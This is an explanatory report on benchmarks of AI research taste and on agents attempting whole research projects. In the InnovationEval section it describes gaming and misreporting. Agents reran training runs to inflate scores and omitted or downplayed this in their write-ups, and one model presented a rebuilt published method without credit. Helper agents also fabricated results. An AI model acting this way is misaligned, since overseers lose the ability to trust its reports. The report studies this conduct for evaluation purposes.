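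Measuring research taste therefore requires a substitute for the missing outcome. Researchers have tried hindsight, scores on predefined problems, expert opinion, citations and later publications. Models look much better on some of these measures than on others.

### Judging the next step in hindsight

Anthropic used hindsight to test how well Claude models choose the next step in research. It collected sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of them, it found a moment where the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Several Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done. It preferred the proposals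 of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, in 51% of comparisons, and those of Claude Mythos Preview in 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments where the researcher's choice could be improved on, so the 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers. If two people forecast the weather equally well, but are compared only on days when one of them did badly, the other will seem better. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's choice had been strong, and the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time.

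A model's record on ordinary work would depend on how common each kind of moment is. Suppose it wins 64% of the time at detours and 20% at strong moves, and one moment in ten is a detour. Its overall win rate would be 0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%, or about 24%. It would win half the time only if more than two thirds of all moments were detours. Many real moments are probably neither, so this example only shows how much the win rate depends on which moments are selected.

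The comparison between the two models is more reliable because both were tested on the same 129 moments. Even in an unpaired comparison, the 13-point gap is about 2.1 standard errors, just past the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Access to the session's outcome lets the judge recognise dead ends that nobody could have identified at the time, but it may also lead the judge to prefer lucky guesses to sensible precautions. If an obscure setting turned out to be causing the crash, the judge may favour a proposal to check that setting first, although checking the common causes first is usually quicker. The judge has no evidence of where the model's proposal would have led, because nobody carried it out. It might also favour proposals from its own family of models, though the 20% figure shows that it doesn't always do so.

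*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) addresses the problem of the untried option by using decisions where both branches were followed to the end and scored by the task's own grader. The judge must pick the better next step based on the work done so far. One filter identifies choices that are obvious without any context, and another identifies choices that remain unclear even when the judge can see both branches and their scores. This is a much fairer test, but it needs a task that has a grader and takes few enough resources to run twice.

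*Decision-Centric Research* (2026) counts something as a research decision only if the question recurs, the answer has a set form, and there is a defensible right answer to score against. This excludes even important choices if they have no defensible right answer. The paper lists 24 kinds of decision, and its benchmark covers ten of them.

### Designing experiments and reading them

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most detailed measurement of taste so far. It has eight new machine learning tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and defending models against hostile prompts. Each task gives the researcher a problem and a score, and tests the work in between. To separate taste from coding skill, the model under test only describes experiments in words and interprets the results. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, builds and runs the experiments. Each attempt gets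 40 hours on one H100.

Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with the same coding agent. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure is

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needed ÷ GPU-hours the model needed for the same score

If the model took 20 hours to reach the score that the expert had after 40, the multiplier is 2, and better taste helps as much as a chip that runs experiments twice as fast.

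Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. However, the models' final scores relative to the experts' doubled only every 14.6 months, with no significant acceleration. One likely reason is that scores rise slowly late in a run, so a slightly better model can reach the expert's final score many hours sooner.

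The models were weaker at interpreting results. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best human experts measured the spread between runs in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another seed. Leading models handled noise well in the nanoGPT speedrun, but they had been told to expect it.

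Fable 5.1 was also worse than the humans at stopping runs. It bundled several training runs into one experiment and seldom cancelled a run except because of a bug, while the humans usually changed one thing at a time. More thinking may help. When the researchers made Claude Opus 5 think at length between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would abandon a run. It became about 1.4 times as efficient, but the confidence interval is also consistent with no improvement.

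An accurate prediction of an experiment's result can make running it unnecessary. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results in the same run. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from guessing that the score would stay the same and the error that seed noise makes unavoidable.

None of the 540 classified submissions contained a component new to the literature. Neither did the experts' submissions, of which 72% combined known parts, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% altered a known part. Perhaps the tasks don't reward invention within 40 GPU-hours.

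#### Taking the score away

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how much a fixed score helps an agent. For four of the tasks, they removed the validation data and the scoring code, and told the model only that a hidden score existed. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models built their own tests. Opus 5 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected in the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data. Results on that set-aside data often predicted the hidden score poorly.

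Four tasks are too few for either drop to be statistically significant. The experts in the baseline could also see their scores, which makes the comparison unfair to the models. Still, a loss of about half is a plausible first estimate of how much harder research gets when nobody supplies a score to improve.

### Judging proposals that nobody has run

Picking a problem usually means comparing proposals before there are any results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can do this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, starting from questions behind real projects in an Anthropic fellowship. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

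Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After the discussions, agreement with researchers outside the pair rose to 68%, counting only judgements held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs of proposals where the two scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels on these 92 pairs 77% of the time.

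The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and the other 18 models scored within the range of chance. Chance could also explain Fable 5's lead, because if 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would score about 60% on average. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it was given more time to think, and it improved in a second version of the test as well, which is harder to explain by chance.

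Models misjudge proposals partly because they reward a proposal for answering the question that prompted it, a habit that helps them in other tasks. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to do this, but the models often did it anyway when both proposals came from the same question. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points on 18 such pairs. On the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%, according to the summary of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong.

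Readers there objected that the researchers had discussed their answers and the models had not. One of the benchmark's authors agreed that it would be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. The 77% also comes from unusually clear cases. The humans' 53% on ordinary cases is just as important for the comparison with coding, because a test suite would be useless to a programmer if its results depended so much on who ran it.

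The discussions also show why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Experiments could eventually settle the first kind of disagreement but not the second.

#### Citations and benchmark results

*TastyBench* used citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations, as a stand-in instead of expert opinion. Models compared summaries of papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, with the results left out, and their choices produced a ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at predicting the ranking by citation velocity. These models are from 2025, and the ranking covered only 38 papers. Citations are also a flawed measure, as *TastyBench* acknowledges.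 A paper may gather them because its authors are famous or because it came out at the right moment, so a model could have excellent taste and still predict them badly.

Benchmark results are closer to what a researcher wants to know. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests whether models can predict, from descriptions of two competing ideas, which one did better on a set of benchmarks. Without special training, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now well over a year old, did no better than chance, even when they could look up related papers. The study attributes the failure to poor elicitation, meaning the models needed a better setup to show what they could do.

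Later work supports this. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained smaller models on many such comparisons from public leaderboards, and these models matched or outperformed leading ones. So some of this skill can be trained, at least for language-processing research with a leaderboard. The study hasn't yet shown that the predictions help anyone choose better projects.

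### What happens when people carry out the ideas

The most direct way to find out whether an idea is good is to give it to a competent researcher. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) recruited 43 experts and assigned each one an idea at random, written either by another expert or by a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas before and after execution. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average changes:

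| What reviewers scored | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness and the human experts' ideas scored 4.83. After execution, the AI ideas fell to 4.13, while the experts' ideas stayed about the same at 4.78. The difference between the two scores after execution is not statistically significant.

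One cause may be the way the system selected its ideas. It generated about 4,000 rough ideas on each topic and used a tournament to pick the most promising. Like picking the best of many seeds, this favours ideas that look better than they are. A person who submits one idea after thinking about it for days has done less of this kind of selection. The system is also at least 18 months old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models. Even expert reviewers couldn't see the weakness before somebody did the work, and that result is more lasting. AI reviewers may miss different things. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that they concentrate on technical validity and give novelty too little weight.

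In *IdeaTaste*, a newer and much larger comparison, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared ideas without carrying them out. They gave models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with the papers that people published in the same areas in 2026. They divided each idea into five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A match on a rare part counted for more than a match on a common one.

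The 2026 human papers don't match each other closely either, scoring only 10.5% to 13.9% by this measure, depending on the area. The models' proposals averaged 18% of that human level, and generating up to 17 times as many didn't close the gap. The proposals matched human papers far more often on problems and motivations than on approaches and plans.

Zhong and colleagues had experts review AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which, to test whether the proposals that matched no human paper might be better than the papers. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and were furthest behind in expected success, and the proposals that no human paper resembled did worst. This makes it less likely that the models had found good ideas that people overlooked, but the experts were again judging work that had not been carried out. Several of the models were also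 small and inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared newer models' work in political economy with published studies by a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *IdeaTaste*, by contrast, the models found the right topics but not the right methods. The fields and models differ too much to say which pattern is typical. Matching the topics a field is working on is also a lower standard than finding a better question than a leading researcher's.

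### Can models learn taste?

Anthropic makes three arguments that a lack of taste may not hold AI research back for long. The first is that taste may be "just another AI capability" that models lack for a while and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. The second is that most progress doesn't need much taste. New ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. The third is that even if models never develop good taste, people can set the direction while agents do everything else, so each researcher can direct far more work. Anthropic concedes that it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce this kind of judgement.

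The second argument is only partly convincing. Incremental research still involves constant choices about what to try, and on *TasteVal* those choices greatly affected how much computing a result took. But models have been acquiring this kind of taste quickly, so the argument may hold for a different reason than the one Anthropic gives.

The main objection to the first argument is that taste lacks the training signal that made it feasible to train models to code. By Karpathy's criteria, choosing a research direction is neither efficient to practise nor easy to reward. *Thoughts on Scaling Taste* argues that subjective skills will require more than inventing a substitute check and applying the methods that worked for maths and code. Developers would also have to work out when and how to use human judgement.

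*Research is exploration* adds that taste is a set of rules of thumb learned from experiments, rather than a general ability, and that these rules become less reliable as a field moves on. If so, a model trained on the outcomes of old research will be best at judging old research. But agents that run many experiments would get fresh experience faster than people do.

A leading company could afford to give a model extensive practice on short research projects. At $282 per attempt, 100,000 attempts at tasks like *TasteVal*'s would cost about $28 million. Nothing comparable is possible for decisions that take a team six months to test. Developers could instead reward a model whenever a trained predictor rates its idea highly, as *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success* suggests. This would be quick, but it could teach the model to write ideas that look good on paper, which was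 already the main strength of the AI ideas in the execution study.

Much therefore depends on whether taste learned on problems with a score carries over to problems without one. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors expects companies to train models on scored problems by default, and is unsure whether the taste will carry over. The author also doubts that improving on one hard-to-check benchmark helps much with others, because models would probably be much stronger already if it did.

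The *TasteVal* tasks without a visible score provide some evidence that taste carries over. Claude Opus 5 was 8 times as efficient as Claude Opus 4.5 with a visible score and about 9 times as efficient without one, so the newer model had improved at more than raising a score it could see. But the researchers still chose the problem and used a hidden score to judge the results.

There is no such trend on *TASTE*, where nearly all the models, released within a year of each other, scored close to chance. Models may not be getting better at judging proposals, or 92 pairs with noisy labels may be too few to show a slow improvement. If a model's agreement with the labels rose from 50% to 55%, a test of this size would probably not detect it. Experts also agree with each other on only 77% of even the clearest pairs, so a model with better judgement than theirs might not score any higher than they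 do.

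## Whole research projects carried out by agents

An agent that carries out a whole research project has to decide what would answer the question, run experiments, drop some ideas and pursue others, and write up the results. An early mistake can spoil everything after it. A project is also harder to grade than any of its steps, because it ends in a paper or a new method, and nobody can specify in advance what a good one will contain.

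Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, distinguish three ways of grading such projects:

- A computer works out a fixed score. This is objective and costs little, but it works only if somebody can reduce success to a number.
- Conference reviewers judge the agent's paper without knowing who wrote it. They can do this for any kind of project, but each has only a few hours and they often disagree.
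- Experts who have worked on the same question judge the paper. They can go into depth, but they are scarce, a review can take days, and they know that an AI system did the work.

### Trying to beat a published method

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took their fixed scores from five published papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025, on subjects such as reinforcement learning and using text to search for images. They removed each paper's new method from its code and kept the data, the older methods and the scoring program. The agent had to devise a method that beat the older ones, using one chip, 12 to 24 hours, and $10 to $20 of model fees.

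An agent running GPT-5 tried each project three times. It beat the older methods in one of the 15 runs, by 11.5%. The project in that run was about explaining the predictions of models that read time series, and the agent also beat the paper's own method. On average it completed only 26.5% of the sub-tasks, most of which involve trying the method on another data set. Agents running Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable.

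One success in 15 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 32%, and all three models date from 2025, so the figure is a poor estimate of what agents can do now. Garikaparthi and colleagues describe an agent that was impatient, managed its time badly and trusted weak ideas too much, and later studies found that newer agents still had these faults.

*ResearchGym* also reports the agent's score divided by the original authors' score, a ratio that can be high even when the agent has improved nothing. If the older method scores 90 and the authors' method scores 100, an agent that resubmits the older method gets 0.9. RE-Bench's formula, which subtracts the starting score first, would give it zero. Neither formula distinguishes a new idea from a well-known trick borrowed from another field, so someone has to read the agent's work to find out whether it has discovered anything.

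### Sending the paper to reviewers

The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, is the best-known attempt to pass peer review. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe how it works:

1. It proposes research ideas and discards any that are too close to published work.
2. It writes code and runs experiments, trying several versions at each stage and continuing from the best.
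3. It writes a paper from its notes and plots.
4. It reviews the paper.

With the organisers' consent, Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers written by their AI system to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers they were judging were AI-written, but not which ones. Only one of the three, with scores of 6, 7 and 6, averaged above the acceptance threshold. Yamada and colleagues withdrew it, as they had planned to do with any AI-written paper, but the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it otherwise.

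This was the first time a paper written entirely by AI had passed standard peer review, but the workshop was not very selective. It accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, so about two out of three average papers would have been accepted at the workshop. Yamada and colleagues reviewed the papers themselves and thought that one was good enough for the workshop and none for the main conference.

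People had also picked the most promising outputs at every stage, checking that the idea suited the workshop and that the code worked. Yamada and colleagues point out that without this selection the system would still have written the same three papers, along with many others and at greater cost. But someone would still have had to pick out the good papers from the rest.

#### How reliable the reviewers are

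In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, another leading conference, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field*, report a larger repeat from 2021, in which the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers. If they had drawn lots at that rate, they would have disagreed on

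2 × 0.227 × (1 − 0.227) ≈ 35.1%

of them. The reviewers' judgement therefore removed only about a third of the disagreement that pure chance would have produced. Some of the rest came from papers that could reasonably have gone either way. When Beygelzimer and colleagues allowed for decisions that committee members had marked as borderline, disagreement fell to 16.0%.

One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, and 14.9% of rejected papers would have been accepted on a second try. A developer who submitted ten papers like the rejected ones would therefore have about an 80% chance of at least one acceptance, and could announce it without mentioning the rejections.

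Cortes and Lawrence (2021) reanalysed the 2014 data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. After they corrected for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in scores reflected the individual reviewer's opinion. Scores did not correlate with the citations that accepted papers had received seven years later, although they did for rejected papers. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. If that still holds, a rejection is better evidence about the quality of an agent's work than an acceptance is.

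The AI Scientist's own reviewing program seems at first to do as well as people. It combines five AI-written reviews into one decision, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected ones) matches that of a second human committee. But it makes the opposite mistakes:

| Reviewer | Turns down papers that got in | Lets in papers that didn't | Balanced accuracy |
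| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 52% | 17% | 66% |
| AI Scientist's reviewer, on papers from 2025 | 17% | 52% | 66% |

A lenient reviewer is a problem for anyone sorting through agents' output, because most of it is weak. If 10 papers out of 100 were good, then at these rates the program would accept about 8 of them and 47 of the others. Only 15% of its selection would be good, compared with 24% of the human committee's. Yamada and colleagues used the program to show that newer models write better papers. That trend may be real, because a lenient reviewer can still rank papers correctly, but the program's rating of recent papers as close to workshop standard is less reliable.

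### Asking the people who had done the research

Kirgis and colleagues run what they call shadow evaluations. They give an agent the main question of a good paper that isn't public yet, so that the agent can't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who know the question thoroughly, then grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

They did this in 2026 with two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One is about whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits that researchers control separately by changing the model's parameters. The other is about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as hospital records. These models get worse without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design a detector that detects real drops in accuracy without access to the right answers. The detector also had to exploit a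 property specific to this type of model.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 of model credits, additional money for chips, and full internet access. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped decide how much compute would be enough. Their grades were low:

| Criterion | Personality traits | Accuracy detector |
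| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The engineering went well. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and retrieved reviews of their drafts by email. Humans helped only a little, mainly by fixing a bug in OpenClaw, extending the five-day deadline by a day, and asking for a more readable final draft. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on an error they couldn't resolve. An earlier agent with a similar set-up and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already built and released an iPhone app, so agents with much the same tools were far better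 at ordinary coding than at research.

The agents' first ideas were also good, and both graders found them similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data sets, which could easily miss a real effect, and treated each failure as final. In the personality project, the agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on one method after five. In the detector project, the agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed direction again, although it had more than 100 hours left. Both agents had started with their most ambitious idea, so discarding ideas too quickly left them with the least interesting ones.

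After the agent failed to build the detector, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, said it was "a huge leap" to conclude this from a few failed attempts. Nguyen respected only one result, a more general detector that beat two existing ones on artificial data. It ranked harmful changes above harmless ones 76% of the time on that data, but only 60% of the time on real data, where guessing would give 50%.

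More time or money would probably not have made either project succeed. Both agents used less than half of their model credits, and one declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents are poor at estimating how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work far more slowly. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have led to automatic rejection.

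#### What the AI reviewers added

A separate copy of the model read each of the agents' finished drafts as a conference reviewer would, and it never accepted one in 15 rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that human graders made later, such as the hand-picked data. But it listed serious flaws alongside dozens of minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They usually responded by narrowing a claim or adding a caveat, and by the end the AI reviewer was criticizing "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers".

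A program that could reliably tell good research from bad would be useful beyond this experiment, because developers could use its verdicts as rewards in training. The 15 rejections don't show that the AI reviewer can do this, because both final papers were bad and a program that rejected everything would have had the same record. Researchers would have to test the reviewer on good papers as well, including the ones the graders wrote themselves.

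Its verdicts were also too mild, mostly a "weak reject" for work that the experts thought was nowhere near acceptable. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, one of the outside tools the agents consulted, even recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports, although their other reviewers were much harsher. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that the Stanford tool can't be trusted on its own.

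#### A second model, and the limits of two papers

To check that OpenClaw wasn't to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent instead spent nearly all of the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on going through ideas, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing. It did find real data to test its detector on, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new.

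That makes it less likely that one faulty scaffold explains the result, though neither scaffold was built for research. Outside experts quoted in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story, thought stricter controls on the agent would fix some of the failures. Kirgis and colleagues tried to improve their agent, partly by asking Claude Fable 5 to rewrite it. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single example, much as the research agents had done.

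The other limits come from the method. Two papers are a very small sample, and their authors knew they were grading an AI system and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. The agents also had to submit a paper whatever happened, which may have pushed them towards a negative result. The core team includes people known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), two of the study's leaders, acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for their position in this debate, and want people who disagree with them to help run future tests. Twelve collaborators had predicted the results beforehand, giving a median chance of 30% to a "weak accept" or better, so the group didn't regard failure as certain. A grader's mild preference for their own approach also wouldn't easily explain grades as low as 1 and 2 out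 of 6.

### Rediscovering a method that works

Nobody knew whether the detector that Kirgis and colleagues asked for was possible, but the task in Epoch AI's InnovationEval had a known solution. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how InnovationEval tests whether an agent can match a recent discovery that its model has never seen, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). In this post-training technique, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes.

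GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing technique to improve on, but no internet access. Epoch AI measured how much of SDPO's gain over that technique each agent achieved.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35%, but it also made training much slower. A method that doubles the time per training step completes only half as many steps in the same time, so it may lose much of its advantage. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar running times and excluded gains that didn't come from the method itself, the share fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from earlier techniques that GPT-5.6 Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

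#### Inflated scores and misleading write-ups

When the agents stopped making progress, both repeated near-identical training runs, which raises the best score by luck alone. Both agents' reasoning shows they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them. Owen and Bye think this was probably gaming, but they can't tell how much was deliberate and how much was confusion.

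The write-ups were also misleading because they described the new methods at length, although these did little, and barely mentioned the earlier work that the agents had drawn on. Very little in them was false, so a reader checking individual sentences might have found nothing wrong. Epoch AI's researchers had to go through the transcripts and runs to find out what had raised the scores. That takes far more work than reading a score, and it reduces the time an agent saves.

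#### When the model knew the answer

By the time Epoch AI finished, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It presented the method without mentioning SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. The change it then presented as its main novelty contributed little to its score. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original.

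Owen and Bye conclude that agents have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out. The shadow evaluations support the second point, since the agents there began with reasonable ideas but lost them in testing. But Edward Raff found that people also have trouble rebuilding a method from a paper, so falling short of SDPO when given the paper isn't a weakness peculiar to AI.

### How high the bar was

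All these studies compared agents with successful human research. SDPO became a benchmark because it worked, and *ResearchGym* used papers that conferences had singled out for praise. Many competent researchers who spend 3,000 GPU-hours on an open question find nothing as good as SDPO, and NeurIPS rejected about three quarters of its submissions in 2021. The results therefore show that agents don't reliably match good published work, but the studies didn't test how agents compare with an ordinary researcher. That would require giving other researchers the same question and budget, as *TasteVal* did for shorter, scored projects.

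How the agents failed is more informative than the fact that they failed. An experienced researcher with most of the budget left wouldn't normally abandon six ideas in 14 hours, or drop a proven method after a few bad experiments. Agents from three generations of models gave up in similar ways, under different scaffolds and grading methods.

### Why only one study found gaming

Kirgis and colleagues read their agents' logs and code and found no significant gaming. The agents began with claims that would have made attractive papers and dropped those claims when the evidence contradicted them. Helper agents invented or misreported results in five cases, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five. Seven of 11 collaborators had expected selective reporting.

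The contrast with InnovationEval may depend on the task at least as much as on the model. The two main shadow evaluations used Claude Opus 4.8, but GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both studies. In the repeat of the detector project, it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result, whereas in InnovationEval it repeated runs to inflate its score and didn't disclose them. This evidence is thin because it comes from only one project in each study.

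The tasks gave the agents different incentives to cheat. Agents in InnovationEval had to produce a higher number, which a lucky rerun can do. In a shadow evaluation, a lucky number helps little unless it supports an argument that reviewers accept, and agents can legitimately finish with an honest negative result. The agents there took a different shortcut and made their claims so modest that nobody could call them false.

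The two groups also defined gaming differently. Kirgis and colleagues counted work as gaming only if it hid or misrepresented evidence to support a more attractive conclusion. Some of their collaborators thought that settling early for a negative result was similar to gaming, because it let the agent finish without solving the problem. Under that broader definition, the studies would disagree much less.

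### Models that nobody has tested this way

The strongest models in these studies that had not already seen the answer were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. Fable 5's result may understate what Anthropic's technology could do. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research, which is one reason they left it out of their study. These limits may have held it back in InnovationEval, although it still led the nanoGPT speedrun.

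Tests of this kind also go out of date quickly, because once a paper is public, the next models are likely to learn it during training, as GPT-6 Astra apparently did with SDPO. Epoch AI therefore needs a new discovery for each generation of models, and Kirgis and colleagues need new unpublished papers whose authors are willing to grade. Kirgis and colleagues plan to use more papers and to test GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Epoch AI also plans to continue, but its list of publications up to 18 November 2026 includes no new round of InnovationEval, so Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have no result on a discovery they hadn't seen.

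*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these two newest models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The tasks were general professional work and did not require discovering a new training method. FrontierML, a benchmark of 25 machine learning research challenges from Synthetic Sciences, is closer to a whole research project. Agents get 12 hours with H100 chips and have to devise their own experiments and measures of success. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, a short news item from November 2026, all five models tested fell below the target.

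## Large training runs and limited computing power

The agents in these tests had a few chips for hours or days. A company that trains a leading model uses tens of thousands of chips for months, and it mainly wants to know whether a new method helps at that size. The most decisive test is a full-size training run, which is also the most expensive experiment to repeat. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, a very large model from early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges gives about 185 million GPU-hours, or $370 million at a typical rental price of $2 an hour. Eight such runs, the number the nanoGPT speedrun requires for a record, would have cost about $3 billion.

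A test suite that takes a minute on a laptop costs a fraction of a cent. Large software projects have slower tests, but programmers can spread them over many machines or rerun only the one that failed. The steps of a training run can't be separated this way, because each adjustment to the parameters starts from the result of the previous one. Software tests also run on the code users will get, while an affordable machine learning experiment usually tests a different, smaller model.

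### How many ideas a budget can test

A simple formula gives the number of ideas a researcher can afford to test:

number of ideas = *G* ÷ (*c* × *n*)

A budget of *G* GPU-hours covers about *G*/(*cn*) ideas, where *c* is the number of GPU-hours per training run and *n* is the number of seeds for each idea. Each agent in InnovationEval had 3,000 GPU-hours. If a run takes 7 GPU-hours and each idea gets three seeds, that budget covers about 140 ideas. At 700 GPU-hours per run, it covers one. Three seeds is a modest number, since small effects can need dozens of runs. The formula also leaves out the runs of the old method used for comparison.

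Going from 7 to 700 GPU-hours is roughly what it costs to make the model ten times as large. A common approximation for the compute in a training run is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

because the program does about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of text. A larger model also needs more text to make good use of its size. The usual rule of thumb, from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, is about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 100 million parameters would then get 2 billion tokens, and one with a billion parameters would get 20 billion. The second model has ten times as many parameters and processes ten times as many tokens, so it takes a hundred times as much compute.

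Prime Intellect's trial in May 2026 gives a real value for *c*. Its agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours for about 10,000 runs of a model with 124 million parameters, or 1.4 GPU-hours per run. By the same rule, those hours would have been enough for about 100 runs of a model ten times as large, or a single run of a model a hundred times as large, with about 12 billion parameters. Some commercial models have a trillion parameters.

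### How AI companies divide their compute

Companies spend far more on the work that leads up to a final training run than on the run itself. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share of research and development compute that went into the final runs of released models. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024. Over roughly the following year, it was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments at various sizes, artificial training data, basic research and models the companies never released.

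These shares are rough. The Chinese companies disclosed their spending when they went public, but Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from what is known about each model. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. The OpenAI total of $5 billion comes from press reports about documents for investors, which included projections. Money is also an imperfect measure of computation, because failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs leave chips idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

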